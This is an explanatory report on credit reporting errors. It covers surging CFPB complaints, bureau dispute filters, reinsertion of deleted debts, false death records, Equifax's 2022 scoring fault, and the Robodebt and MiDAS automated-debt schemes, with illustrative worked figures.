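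The bureaus blame much of the increase in complaints on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries. A *mass-filed dispute* is a dispute that such a firm or an automated tool sends in bulk, often without a specific claim of error. Smith, writing for the bureaus' trade association, describes marketing that presents CFPB complaints as a quick way to remove accurate but negative information. A large increase in such complaints would lower the relief rate even if the bureaus treated genuine complaints as well as before.

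The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 88% concerned credit or consumer reporting. Goodwin puts the monthly number of credit reporting complaints at about 70,000 in January 2023 and more than 460,000 in October 2025. One person can file several complaints at once, because the form sends a separate complaint to each company named, up to four.

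Differences between states suggest that the number of complaints depends on more than the number of errors. People in Georgia filed about 518,000 complaints in 2025 and people in Vermont about 1,400. Georgia's rate per person was about 22 times Vermont's. Georgians may have more debts in collection and therefore more errors, but almost certainly not 22 times as many per person. Credit repair marketing could explain part of the gap, and so could greater awareness of the complaint system in some places.

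Mass filing alone does not appear to explain the fall in Experian's relief rate. Total complaints roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. If every additional complaint had been worthless and Experian had handled the rest as before, its rate would have fallen from 20% to about 10%, but it fell below 1%. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also notes that the number of complaints in which Experian reported relief had decreased, which extra worthless complaints alone would not cause. Mass filing is a more plausible explanation at TransUnion, because a doubling of complaints could by itself halve the rate.

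The same test gives a mixed result for the first collapse. There were a little over 150,000 credit reporting complaints in 2019 and more than 619,000 about the three bureaus alone in 2021. That growth could have lowered a 25% relief rate to about 6%, most of the way to the reported figure. It cannot explain why the rate then rose to about 50% while complaints stayed at their new level.

Companies can return a complaint without addressing it if they believe it is fraudulent. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints for this reason, and a single nationwide bureau, which the CFPB does not name, returned more than 90% of them. The CFPB leaves these complaints out of its public database. If ProPublica used that database, Experian's rate was under 1% even among the complaints that the company had not returned as fraudulent.

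A third possible explanation is that Experian changed what it counts as relief. If it started to count only corrections of proven errors, and not routine updates, its rate could have fallen without any change in how it handled people's files. In June 2026 the CFPB stated that companies had been using different definitions of relief, and it issued a new manual to standardise them. It also reported that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, so reported relief rose overall even as Experian's rate fell sharply. Nothing Experian has told ProPublica confirms that it changed its definition.

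### What a filter throws away

A bureau that receives many worthless disputes will want to filter them out before anyone reads them. Suppose it receives 1,000,000 disputes, of which 200,000 are genuine and 800,000 are bulk filings that dispute accurate information. If its filter stops 90% of the bulk filings and 15% of the genuine disputes, it discards 720,000 bulk filings and 30,000 genuine disputes.

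By most standards this is a good filter, since 96% of what it discards is worthless. It reduces the workload from 1,000,000 disputes to 250,000, of which 68% are genuine. Yet 30,000 people with real errors on file get no investigation, and many of them will not know why. The example also favors the filter by assuming that no bulk filing is genuine. Some customers of credit repair firms do have real errors, and if 5% of the discarded bulk filings were genuine, the filter would reject another 36,000 genuine disputes.

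A bureau could lose fewer genuine claims by asking people to confirm that they sent the disputes it stopped. If people confirmed 80% of the 30,000 genuine claims, only 6,000 would be lost. The bureau would have to send 750,000 messages, but a text message costs far less than an investigation.

The bureaus' filters were crude. One form letter cited wording similar to that of 20 or more other complaints within 45 days. According to Clyburn, Experian considered the ink color and font of mailed disputes, and TransUnion looked for several envelopes of the same size and color. The CFPB found that its own sample letters, and language recommended by the FTC, could trigger the filters. Of the complaints that the CFPB had traced to unique sources, Experian attributed nearly half to third parties.

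Between 2019 and 2021 the bureaus discarded at least 13.8 million direct disputes without investigation because they suspected that unauthorised third parties had sent them. The true number is higher, since Experian kept no count and TransUnion supplied none for 2019. If 4% of these disputes were genuine, as in the example, the bureaus discarded more than 550,000 genuine disputes. Nobody knows the real share, so Clyburn asked the CFPB to audit a sample.

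The CFPB tested the filters on complaints by comparing results before and after the bureaus relaxed them in 2022. A filter that removes mostly worthless complaints should raise the relief rate among the rest. In the example, if staff correct 80% of the genuine disputes they read, the relief rate is 16% without the filter and 54% with it. The agency looked only at complaints that had received an individual response and were handled by staff who worked in both periods. Their relief rate rose from 14% under the strict filters to more than 56% afterwards, whereas relaxing a good filter should have lowered it.

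The CFPB concluded that the filters had been removing complaints that deserved relief. That is probably true, but the filters alone cannot explain a fourfold difference. The bureaus had just been heavily criticized and were spending longer on each complaint, so the same employees may have become more willing to make changes. TransUnion's sample was also lopsided, with about 8,800 complaints from the earlier period and 77,000 from the later one, and some of the company's "staff" accounts appear to have been software.

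Better evidence comes from people who complained again. Nearly 24,000 people whose earlier complaints the bureaus had screened out received relief after the change. Some may have raised a different problem the second time, and some of the relief may have been routine updates. Even so, at least some of these people very likely had a real error when the bureaus screened out their earlier complaints.

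### Disputes written by AI

AI weakens any filter that looks for repeated wording. A credit repair firm can use a language model to word each letter differently, while consumers who ask the same chatbot for help may send letters with similar phrases. In January 2023, the CFPB printed a dispute letter written by ChatGPT and warned that such letters might trigger the bureaus' filters even though a consumer had produced them.

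Suppose AI reduces the share of bulk filings the filter catches from 90% to 50%, and raises the share of genuine disputes it discards from 15% to 25%. The filter then discards 50,000 genuine disputes instead of 30,000. Staff must read 550,000 disputes instead of 250,000, and only 27% of the 550,000 are genuine. A bureau might respond by making the filter stricter, which would discard even more genuine disputes.

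It is unclear how much AI has contributed to the increase in complaints so far. In its report on 2025, the CFPB asserts that language models and AI agents let "bad actors" overwhelm the system with duplicate and spurious complaints, but it does not estimate how many complaints AI wrote. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI is a more plausible cause of the steeper growth since 2023, though social media advice on credit repair also spread in those years.

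An AI-written letter can also be accurate. Someone who struggles with formal English may use a chatbot to explain that a payment went to the wrong account, and the letter may be clearer than what they could have written alone. A bureau would do better to check whether the complainant is real and whether the evidence supports the claim, because both checks work however the letter was written.

### Data that could separate the explanations

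Well-documented complaints from verified individuals should have become less successful if weaker enforcement caused the fall in relief, but should have succeeded about as often as before if the cause was mass filing, even as the total number of complaints grew. The CFPB could test this by taking a random sample of the complaints each bureau closed without relief in 2024 and 2025 and checking the disputed entries against independent evidence.

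A cheaper test would be to repeat the agency's comparison of identical complaints sent to all three bureaus on the same day. If Equifax corrected half of them in late 2025 and Experian almost none, the number of worthless complaints could not explain the difference, because both companies would have received the same complaints. To rule out differences in how the companies label outcomes, the agency could compare the credit files from before and after the complaints instead of relying on those labels.

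In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing what people write in their complaints, according to *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026). The agency called the published accounts an unrepresentative and one-sided sample. That description is fair, but outside researchers could use the text to find copied wording and to separate specific claims from vague ones. The agency still has the text and could run these tests itself.

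The CFPB has concentrated on changing its complaint portal. The trade association wrote to the CFPB on 27 January 2026 asking, among other things, that complainants supply sensitive details such as their date of birth, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moves to protect credit reporting companies*. About a week later, the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before complaining. They warn that a bureau may ignore a complaint if the person has not first disputed the error with that bureau. By June, the portal also required users to verify an email address and a mobile phone number.

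Verifying phone numbers should make bulk filing harder without stopping many genuine complaints, although people without a stable number may struggle. Requiring people to dispute errors with the bureau first is riskier because the bureaus' records of earlier disputes are unreliable. About 90% of complainants say they have already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. The CFPB reports that between January 2024 and June 2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was above 90% in nearly every month. People often complain to all three at once, so differences this large probably come from the companies' records. The CFPB is considering a new category that would let bureaus return complaints from people who have not disputed first. If Equifax relied on its own records, it could turn away more than half of the people who had already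 disputed.

### Lawsuits and the limits on damages

Consumers can still sue when regulators cut back enforcement. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that breaks the rules carelessly owes the consumer's actual losses and legal fees. For a wilful breach, a court can award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss, as well as punitive damages. Recovering legal fees matters most in small cases, because few lawyers would otherwise spend months on a dispute worth $2,000.

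Rebecca Sheppard's case shows how much persistence a lawsuit can take. The credit report of Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, contained a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent TransUnion another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January, and TransUnion settled shortly after ProPublica told her story, according to a follow-up by ProPublica (2026). The publicity may have contributed as much to the settlement as the lawsuit did.

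Class actions can make a small harm to many people expensive for a company, but the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* limits them. TransUnion had marked people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because their first and last names resembled names on it. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people, but TransUnion had sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period at issue.

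The court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 people could not claim damages in federal court for the false alerts in their files. They lacked *standing*, the right to bring a case, because they had suffered no concrete harm. The court compared their files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. If the award per person stayed the same, the ruling would reduce what TransUnion owed by 77%.

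The ruling is sensible in principle, because an alert that nobody sees does no damage to a reputation. But it works badly as an incentive, because the company avoids damages for false entries that no lender has requested yet, which are the ones it could still correct before they do any harm. Someone who checks her file early and finds such an error may have no federal claim for damages. Ana has a better case because a lender has already refused her. State courts have their own rules on standing and may hear some of the cases that federal courts reject.

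It is hard to tell whether lawsuits make the bureaus more accurate. Consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025 but did not prevent Experian's relief rate from collapsing that year. The industry attributes the growth in lawsuits, too, to credit repair, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026). A company may also find it cheaper to settle with the few people who sue than to improve a process that handles millions of disputes.

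### Deletion by default and payment for delay

A bureau must delete information that nobody can verify, which penalises furnishers that do not reply. Furnishers did become much better at replying on time between 2002 and 2011. But a furnisher can avoid the penalty by confirming whatever its ledger contains, so the rule gives it no reason to investigate well.

Default deletion also makes mass filing more profitable. Suppose a true debt has a 4% chance of being deleted each time someone disputes it, because the creditor misses the deadline. If the chances are independent, a firm that disputes the debt every month for a year has a 39% chance of getting it deleted at least once. The bureaus can reject repeated disputes as frivolous, which limits this tactic.

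Since April 2024, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has entitled a person to 100 rupees, a little over a dollar, for each day beyond 30 that a complaint about credit information remains unresolved. The lender pays if it caused the delay by taking more than 21 days to send corrected data to the credit bureau. If the lender was on time and the bureau was late, the bureau pays. The person does not have to go to court or prove any loss.

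A complaint that is 60 days overdue costs the company 6,000 rupees (roughly $70) in compensation. That is small compared with the harm of a refused mortgage, but large compared with the cost of an investigation. In the earlier example, each extra correction costs $25. About three weeks of compensation would cover that, so a proper check would be worthwhile if it were the only way to avoid paying.

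A company can also avoid the penalty under the Indian rule by wrongly rejecting a complaint on day 29, because the complaint then counts as resolved in time. Like default deletion in America, the rule therefore penalises late answers more reliably than wrong ones. There seems to be no published comparison of Indian credit files before and after the rule took effect, so it is unknown whether the rule has produced more corrections or only faster replies. Companies would have a more direct reason to get the answer right if they had to pay whenever an independent reviewer overturned a rejection, though someone would have to fund the reviewers.

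## Making a correction last

Suppose the card issuer finally traces Ana Morales's March payment and tells the bureau to correct the entry. Her file is now correct, but the false late payment may return next month, and the car lender's refusal still stands. Correcting a record, keeping it correct and fixing the decisions that relied on it are separate tasks, and different companies are often responsible for them.

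### How deleted information comes back

*Reinsertion* is when a credit bureau puts information back in a person's file after deleting it because of a dispute. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows this only if the furnisher certifies that the information is complete and accurate. The bureau must then notify the person in writing within five business days, name the furnisher, and say that the person has the right to add a statement to the file. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing.

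The CFPB found several gaps in Equifax's procedures. Equifax usually *suppressed* a deleted item, which hid it from reports but kept a trace of it in the system. If a furnisher sent the debt again, software could compare it with the trace and block it. In some cases, though, Equifax *hard-deleted* the item and kept no trace, so its software could not recognize the debt if a furnisher sent it again.

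Suppression also failed when the new record differed from the old one, because Equifax generally blocked a returning account only if certain fields matched exactly or differed trivially.

Some furnishers could also use batch files to overwrite information that Equifax might already have corrected. Each monthly file from Ana's card issuer includes a 24-month payment history, so the false March entry could keep coming back for up to two years unless the issuer also corrected its own ledger. Suppressing the whole account would hide her good payments too, so the bureau would have to protect only the March field from updates.

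People who noticed a reinsertion had to start again. Equifax had no dispute code for reinsertions and treated the complaint as a new dispute, without telling the furnisher that the person had already won. Its records of past disputes were spread over several systems, and staff had to piece the results together.

In March 2022, a coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed collection entries in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code in April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

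### A resold debt, field by field

Debt collectors often sell debts to one another, and a sale changes many of the details in the record. Suppose a stranger opened a phone account in Ana's name and never paid the bill. A collector reported the debt, Ana disputed it, and the bureau suppressed it. The collector then sold the debt to a second collector, which added fees and reported it again. The details below are invented.

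| Field | Suppressed record | New record | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reporting | First collector | Second collector | No |
| Collector's account number | 447109 | P-88213 | No |
| Date the collector took the debt | February 2025 | September 2025 | No |
| Balance | $640 | $705 | No |
| Original creditor | Northern Mobile | Northern Mobile | Yes |
| Date of original default | June 2024 | June 2024 | Yes |
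| Social Security number | Ana's | Ana's | Yes |

The CFPB's order does not list the fields that Equifax compared, but a rule that required any of the first four to match would let this debt reappear. The last three should stay the same when a debt is sold. A better rule would compare those three and allow the balance to grow, though it would still miss a debt if the new owner had re-aged it or left out the original creditor.

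A looser rule will sometimes block a genuine debt. If Ana really had defaulted on a second Northern Mobile account in June 2024, the two accounts would look alike. But the mistake would be easy to fix, because the collector could get the debt onto her file by certifying that it was accurate. If the rule missed a match, Ana would have to go through another round of disputes. The bureau can therefore use much looser matching here than when it decides whose file an entry belongs in.

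However, the certification may not be worth much, because a collector that bought the debt as a line in a spreadsheet may have no better evidence than the seller had.

The order requires Equifax to adopt matching rules that identify "likely identical accounts", even when a different furnisher reports them, and to review each year how well its safeguards work. Equifax must also keep a single record of each dispute for three years. The CFPB alleges similar reinsertions at Experian and blames them on a lack of basic matching tools. It kept a claim about reinsertion in its amended complaint of August 2025.

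### How often items return

The best measurement suggests that reinsertion is rare. In its 2015 report, the FTC followed up on the 206 people in its accuracy study whose files had changed after they filed disputes in early 2011. Researchers obtained new reports for 202 of them in autumn 2012 and found that negative information had returned for two people, or 1%. As a share of the 864 items that the bureaus had changed, the rate was 0.2%. The FTC concluded that reinsertion did not appear to be a systemic problem.

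One of the two people got a collection entry removed, which would have raised his score from 576 to 607. The entry then came back with a balance of $817 instead of $487, cancelling the gain. He still said the debt was not his but did not plan to dispute it again, because he thought that would be a waste of time. The other person disputed a phone company account that she said was not hers. Two bureaus removed it, but at one of them it returned as a collection item, with no effect on her score. Both said nobody had told them the items were back, though the FTC says they may have missed or forgotten a notice.

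In both cases the record that came back differed from the deleted one, as we would expect if strict matching had let it through. The FTC did not establish whether strict matching was the cause.

These results don't rule out serious flaws at Equifax. With only two cases among 202 people, the true share could be from about 0.1% to 3.5% from sampling error alone. Even a low rate affects many people at a bureau's scale. Judging by the figures it gave Congress, Equifax changed or deleted roughly 17 million disputed items in 2021. If those items returned at the rate the FTC found, about 40,000 would have been reinserted, although many of the changes were routine updates.

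The FTC also checked each file only once, so it would have missed an item that returned and disappeared again before the check, or one that returned in 2013 or later. Because it counted only negative information, it would also have missed a good account that a bureau restored and then lost again. The 864 items included every kind of change. Debts that collectors can resell presumably return more often than corrected balances do, but the study could not measure the difference from two cases.

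The CFPB's findings also concern a later period, and the agency described how reinsertion could happen but did not estimate how often it did. Reinsertion is probably uncommon after any one correction, but much more likely for people whose deleted debts are sold.

In an older survey, a much larger share of people said that a removed item had come back. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned almost 1,600 people in 2005. According to the FTC, 18% had disputed something on their report, 69% of those said the bureau had removed it, and 13% of that group said it had come back. That is about 26 people out of 200, compared with the FTC's two out of 202. But the respondents were recalling any dispute they had ever made, and nobody compared their reports. Some may have mistaken a similar entry for the old one.

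### When a false record has already spread

Even a permanent correction does not change every copy held by other companies. The e-OSCAR network passes a furnisher's correction on to the other bureaus it reports to, but the car lender still has Ana's June report and the score that came with it. A reseller that combined the three bureaus' reports into one document for a mortgage lender would also have an old copy, and a background-check firm can keep selling a court record that the court has since sealed.

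A false death record can spread from one agency to another. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, records deaths so that it can stop payments. The Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019) describes a hypothetical patient, Mary, who has just left hospital. An employee at the federal health insurance agency misreads her date of discharge as her date of death. That agency reports the death to SSA, which records it without proof and suspends her benefits. Checking her name and Social Security number does not reveal the error, because both are correct.

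The Social Security Administration (SSA) posted 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and determined that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). SSA's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) gave a higher rate, just under a third of 1% of more than three million reports a year. The two rates are hard to compare because 5.6 million is far more than a normal year's deaths and probably includes many old ones. The number of errors was higher than in any year from 2011 to 2017, when SSA corrected between 7,300 and 11,800 a year. These figures cover only the errors that were discovered, usually because the "dead" person visited a Social Security office.

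SSA can correct its own database quickly once that happens. By then it may have sent the false death record to other federal agencies and to the National Technical Information Service (NTIS), part of the Commerce Department, which sells a version of the list called the Death Master File. The board's announcement of its report, *Board Recommends Shifting Death Data Collection to Treasury* (2019), lists banks and credit bureaus among the users. A bank may close Mary's account, and a lender may refuse her credit.

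Corrections reach these users through weekly or monthly update files. Each record in an update starts with A for an addition, C for a change or D for a deletion, according to NTIS's *More DMF Information*. If a bank bought the full file in January and SSA corrected Mary's record in March, the bank would need the March update to learn that she was alive, because later updates would not repeat the deletion. NTIS's *Limited Access Death Master File Non-federal Subscriber Agreement* (2014) warns that a subscriber who misses an update can get a file with the missed correction only by buying the whole file again.

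At 2014 prices, a single copy of the file cost $1,825, while a subscription to the weekly updates cost at least $7,500, more than four times as much. The agreement obliges regular users to buy the updates. According to NTIS's *LADMF Raw Data Products*, buyers may use a single copy for only one quarter, and those who sign its resale agreement must take the weekly updates. Old copies can still circulate despite these rules, and the Social Security Advisory Board noted in 2019 that regular users faced no civil or criminal penalty for failing to buy the updates.

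NTIS tells subscribers to verify a death before acting on it and, if the person proves to be alive, to correct their own copy and notify any organisation they sold the data to. In practice, the person wrongly listed as dead has to do much of the work. SSA gives Mary a letter, which the Atlanta television station WSB-TV identifies as an "Erroneous Death Case" notice, to show to banks, employers and credit agencies. She has to work out which of them have the false record, often when they refuse her.

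State records agencies offer an online service that lets a company check whether a particular person has died without receiving a copy of the database. The company therefore has no copy to keep up to date, although it could still save an answer that later proves wrong.

SSA's corrections can be fragile too. The inspector general reviewed a random sample of 175 of the 24,219 beneficiaries who had a false death on record between 2020 and 2024. In 78 cases, staff had not properly documented why SSA had recorded or removed the death. This resembles Equifax's hard deletion, because staff have no explanation of the earlier mistake to warn them if another death report arrives for the same person. In two other cases, staff had not updated the payment records to restore benefits. If the sample is typical, that happened to about 280 people, though with only two cases the number could be anywhere from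 a few dozen to about 1,000.

### Reopening the decision

SSA keeps the death record and also pays the benefit, so it can correct the decision itself. Its procedures require staff to update the payment records and pay any benefits the person missed. Ana's lender was never obliged to lend to her, and it learns of the correction only if someone tells it.

Mortgage lenders can use *rapid rescoring* to bring a corrected record into a decision quickly. After the creditor updates the account, the borrower gives the mortgage lender proof of the change, and the lender sends it to the bureau and requests a new score. According to Experian's *What Is a Rapid Rescore?*, the bureau's part often takes two or three days, and only a lender can request the service. Chase's *What is a rapid rescore?* puts an ordinary update at 30 to 60 days, which could be too long for someone trying to buy a house.

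According to American Express' *What Is a Rapid Rescore?*, the lender pays the fee for a rapid rescore and cannot pass it on to the borrower. A mortgage lender may find this worthwhile if a better score could save a profitable loan. It has little reason to pay if the borrower would still not qualify for the loan or already qualifies for its best rate.

Rapid rescoring would not have helped Ana while the card issuer insisted that she had paid late, because the creditor has to update its record first. The service is also for applications in progress, and even then Chase says only that the lender "may" update the application with the new score. Ana's lender has already refused her, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act's correction provisions do not require it to reconsider.

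People who accepted a worse loan because of an error have a similar problem. Suppose that after the refusal Ana borrowed $25,000 from another lender for five years at 12% interest, when an accurate report would have got her 7%. She pays about $61 more a month, or nearly $3,700 over the whole loan. Correcting her file does not change that contract. She can try to refinance, but that would not recover the extra interest she has already paid.

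A duty to reconsider could be limited to corrections that move the applicant's score across one of the lender's cutoffs. To check this, the lender could rescore the original report with only the false item changed, as FICO did for the FTC's accuracy study. In that study, 52 of the 206 people with a corrected report moved to a better risk tier for car loans. Even if all 206 had recently applied for a car loan, a lender using those tiers would have had to reopen only about a quarter of the applications.

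## When one fault affects many people

Ana Morales's card issuer credited her March payment to another customer. If its software makes this mistake whenever two customers have similar names, thousands of other people may also be wrongly recorded as paying late. A *systematic error* is one fault in a rule, data feed or program that makes many people's inputs or scores wrong.

Suppose the software has misposted payments for 10,000 customers, and 3% of them dispute their entries. If every investigation succeeds, the issuer corrects 300 entries and leaves 9,700 false. The dispute provisions of the Fair Credit Reporting Act require the issuer to correct Ana's entry, but not to look for other customers with the same error. An employee can therefore follow the procedure by fixing her entry and closing the case, even if the software is still misposting payments.

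Systematic errors are in one respect easier to repair than isolated ones, though the fault behind them is hard to notice. Once the issuer understands the fault, it can search its ledger for every payment the software handled in the same way and correct all 10,000 entries, including those of people who never read their reports.

### A fixed date at Equifax

Equifax began sending lenders inaccurate scores in 2022 after a change to a scoring server on 17 March. The CFPB found that some scoring models then calculated date-based inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) lists the number of inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account among the inputs at risk.

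A fault like this can raise or lower scores. Suppose the fixed date was 1 September 2021 (an invented date), the software ignored anything dated after it, and a woman applied for a loan on 1 April 2022.

| Input | Correct value | Value from the fixed date | Likely effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account (opened 1 April 2012) | 10 years | 9 years 5 months | Lower |
| Late payments in the past 24 months (one on 1 March 2020) | 0 | 1 | Lower |
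| Inquiries in the past month (two in March 2022) | 2 | 0 | Higher |

Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, partly fixed the fault on 6 April and finished on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state. The company therefore took five days to start investigating and another 17 to fix the fault completely. The settlement does not explain who first noticed the odd scores, or why Equifax did not restore the old code on 22 March. A similar New York settlement, described in Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*, requires the company to check its customers' incident reports at least weekly, which suggests that reports from lenders may have helped Equifax notice the fault.

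Lenders first heard from Equifax around 20 May, six weeks after the fix. A source in the credit resale industry told National Mortgage Professional that Equifax was not notifying consumers.

### How many people had a wrong score

Published figures for the Equifax fault range from 139,000 people to about 4 million, but they are mostly compatible because they count different things. Freddie Mac (2022), a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, reported Equifax's estimate of the share of reports that might be affected. In August of that year, Equifax (2022) published a count of large score changes. The broadest count, in Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), is the number of people covered by a lawsuit.

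| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% of reports | Any possible effect | Freddie Mac |
| About 4 million people | Any difference in a score or date-based input sent to a third party | Orrick |
| Over 600,000 people | Score at least 10 points too low | CFPB |
| Under 300,000 people | Score at least 25 points too high or too low | Equifax |
| 139,000 people | Score at least 25 points too low | CFPB |

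The CFPB's figures come from Equifax's own analysis. If the last two rows cover the same group of people, up to about 160,000 had scores at least 25 points too high. Few of them would have complained, and their lenders took on more risk than they knew.

Most of the changes were small. According to National Mortgage Professional's source, Equifax told resellers that about 88% of mortgage scores had not changed, under 9% had moved by 10 points or less, and fewer than 1% had moved by more than 20 points. That is why the total falls so quickly from 4 million to 300,000 as the threshold rises.

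All these counts leave some people out. The figure of about 51,000 residents with lowered scores in Pennsylvania's settlement covers only people seeking credit. An unknown number of others had wrong scores in "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a credit report.

### Why disputes could not have found it

The fault arose after a file left the database, when the server calculated the inputs for a score, so the file contained nothing to dispute. A refused applicant would have received the wrong score in an adverse action notice but could not have known it was wrong, because scores normally change from month to month. An applicant whose score was 676 in March and 701 in May would probably assume that a balance had fallen.

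Equifax later argued in its defence that people can dispute facts such as payment history, whereas a score is a professional judgement, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit*. This is a fair description of a score that a model calculates as intended, since nobody can look up the true value, but a score based on the wrong date is not anyone's judgement of the borrower. Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (2023) reports that the court let the accuracy claim proceed.

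### Repairing the decisions

The repair went better in one way than it does after most individual disputes, because Equifax could work out who had received a wrong score without anyone having to complain first. It compared the faulty scores with simulated ones that left out the error, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). It then sent updated scores to lenders.

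Lenders used the new scores in different ways. For mortgage applications still in progress, Freddie Mac required lenders to update the file and run it through its automated underwriting software again, according to HousingWire. For completed loans, Fannie Mae, the other big government-backed mortgage buyer, based the fees it charges lenders on the corrected score, according to its letter *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022). The letter did not require lenders to reconsider their decisions. This helped borrowers whose true scores were too low, since they kept their loans. It did not help people whom lenders had refused, because the letter covered only completed loans.

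Equifax also offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that gave customers the rate they should have had. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) reports that dozens had done so by March 2024. Lenders could decline, and a customer whose lender did nothing had to find out about the error and ask.

In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action, while denying that it had broken the law. That is $25 for each of the 4 million people before legal fees and other costs, though payments may be larger because only those who file a claim will receive one. Each claimant will receive the same amount, whether they lost a mortgage or their score moved by one point. The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) by Gibbs Mura,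 one of the law firms that sued.

The other Equifax coding error of March 2022 duplicated collection entries in 46,400 files. Anyone who read their report could see the duplicates, but the error affected entries that people had already disputed, so it harmed those who had tried to correct their files. While removing the duplicates, Equifax found 10,000 more that its systems had generated since January 2020. Some had presumably been in files for two years, and the company found them only because it was looking for similar ones. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a $2.2 million settlement covering about 37,000 people.

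### Robodebt: a false assumption about income

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a government program to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and its rule for estimating income was faulty. The tax office recorded people's income by year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme divided annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what people had reported at the time.

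Suppose that in one Australian tax year a student received benefits from July to December, then worked from January to June for A$2,000 a fortnight. The student truthfully reported no income while studying and claimed no benefits while working. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
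|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$1,300 |

The student received A$6,500, so the scheme would calculate a debt of A$5,200, but the true debt is zero. The tax office's figure of A$26,000 for the year is correct, and so is everything the student reported. The error arises when the program uses the annual figure to estimate the student's income in each of the year's 26 fortnights.

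Averaging would have worked for people who earned the same amount all year. But Peter Whiteford, an academic who gave expert evidence to the later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for students and people without standard full-time hours. The method was therefore least reliable for many of the people who move on and off benefits.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some debts dated back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people needed old payslips to prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight.

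### Why four years of warnings did not stop Robodebt

People found the fault early. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry's report by APRA, an Australian financial regulator. Whiteford recalled in ANU Reporter warning about averaging in 2017 and thinking at the time that officials could not possibly have done it.

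Individual appeals also succeeded. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many decisions in which the first tier of an appeals tribunal rejected income averaging. The department did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's second tier, which publishes its decisions. Because each ruling dealt with only one person's debt, the department went on using the method for everyone else. The appeals system worked well for the people who won, but their success did little for those who paid without appealing.

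A Federal Court case ended the practice in November 2019. That month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, and the court ruled that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

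The government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion in 2020, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with about A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers appealed after evidence from the royal commission came to light, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS, so the average would be about A$3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that people who chose an individual assessment will probably wait until at least mid-2028 for payment. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion (The New Daily, 2026), more than three times what it wrongly collected.

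### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared people's benefit claims with wage records from employers. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over each week of the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been working while claiming.

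MiDAS went further than Robodebt by making findings of fraud, in many cases without any employee looking at the evidence. It sent people a questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they did not answer within about ten days, the system could treat their silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment and interest, and the state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

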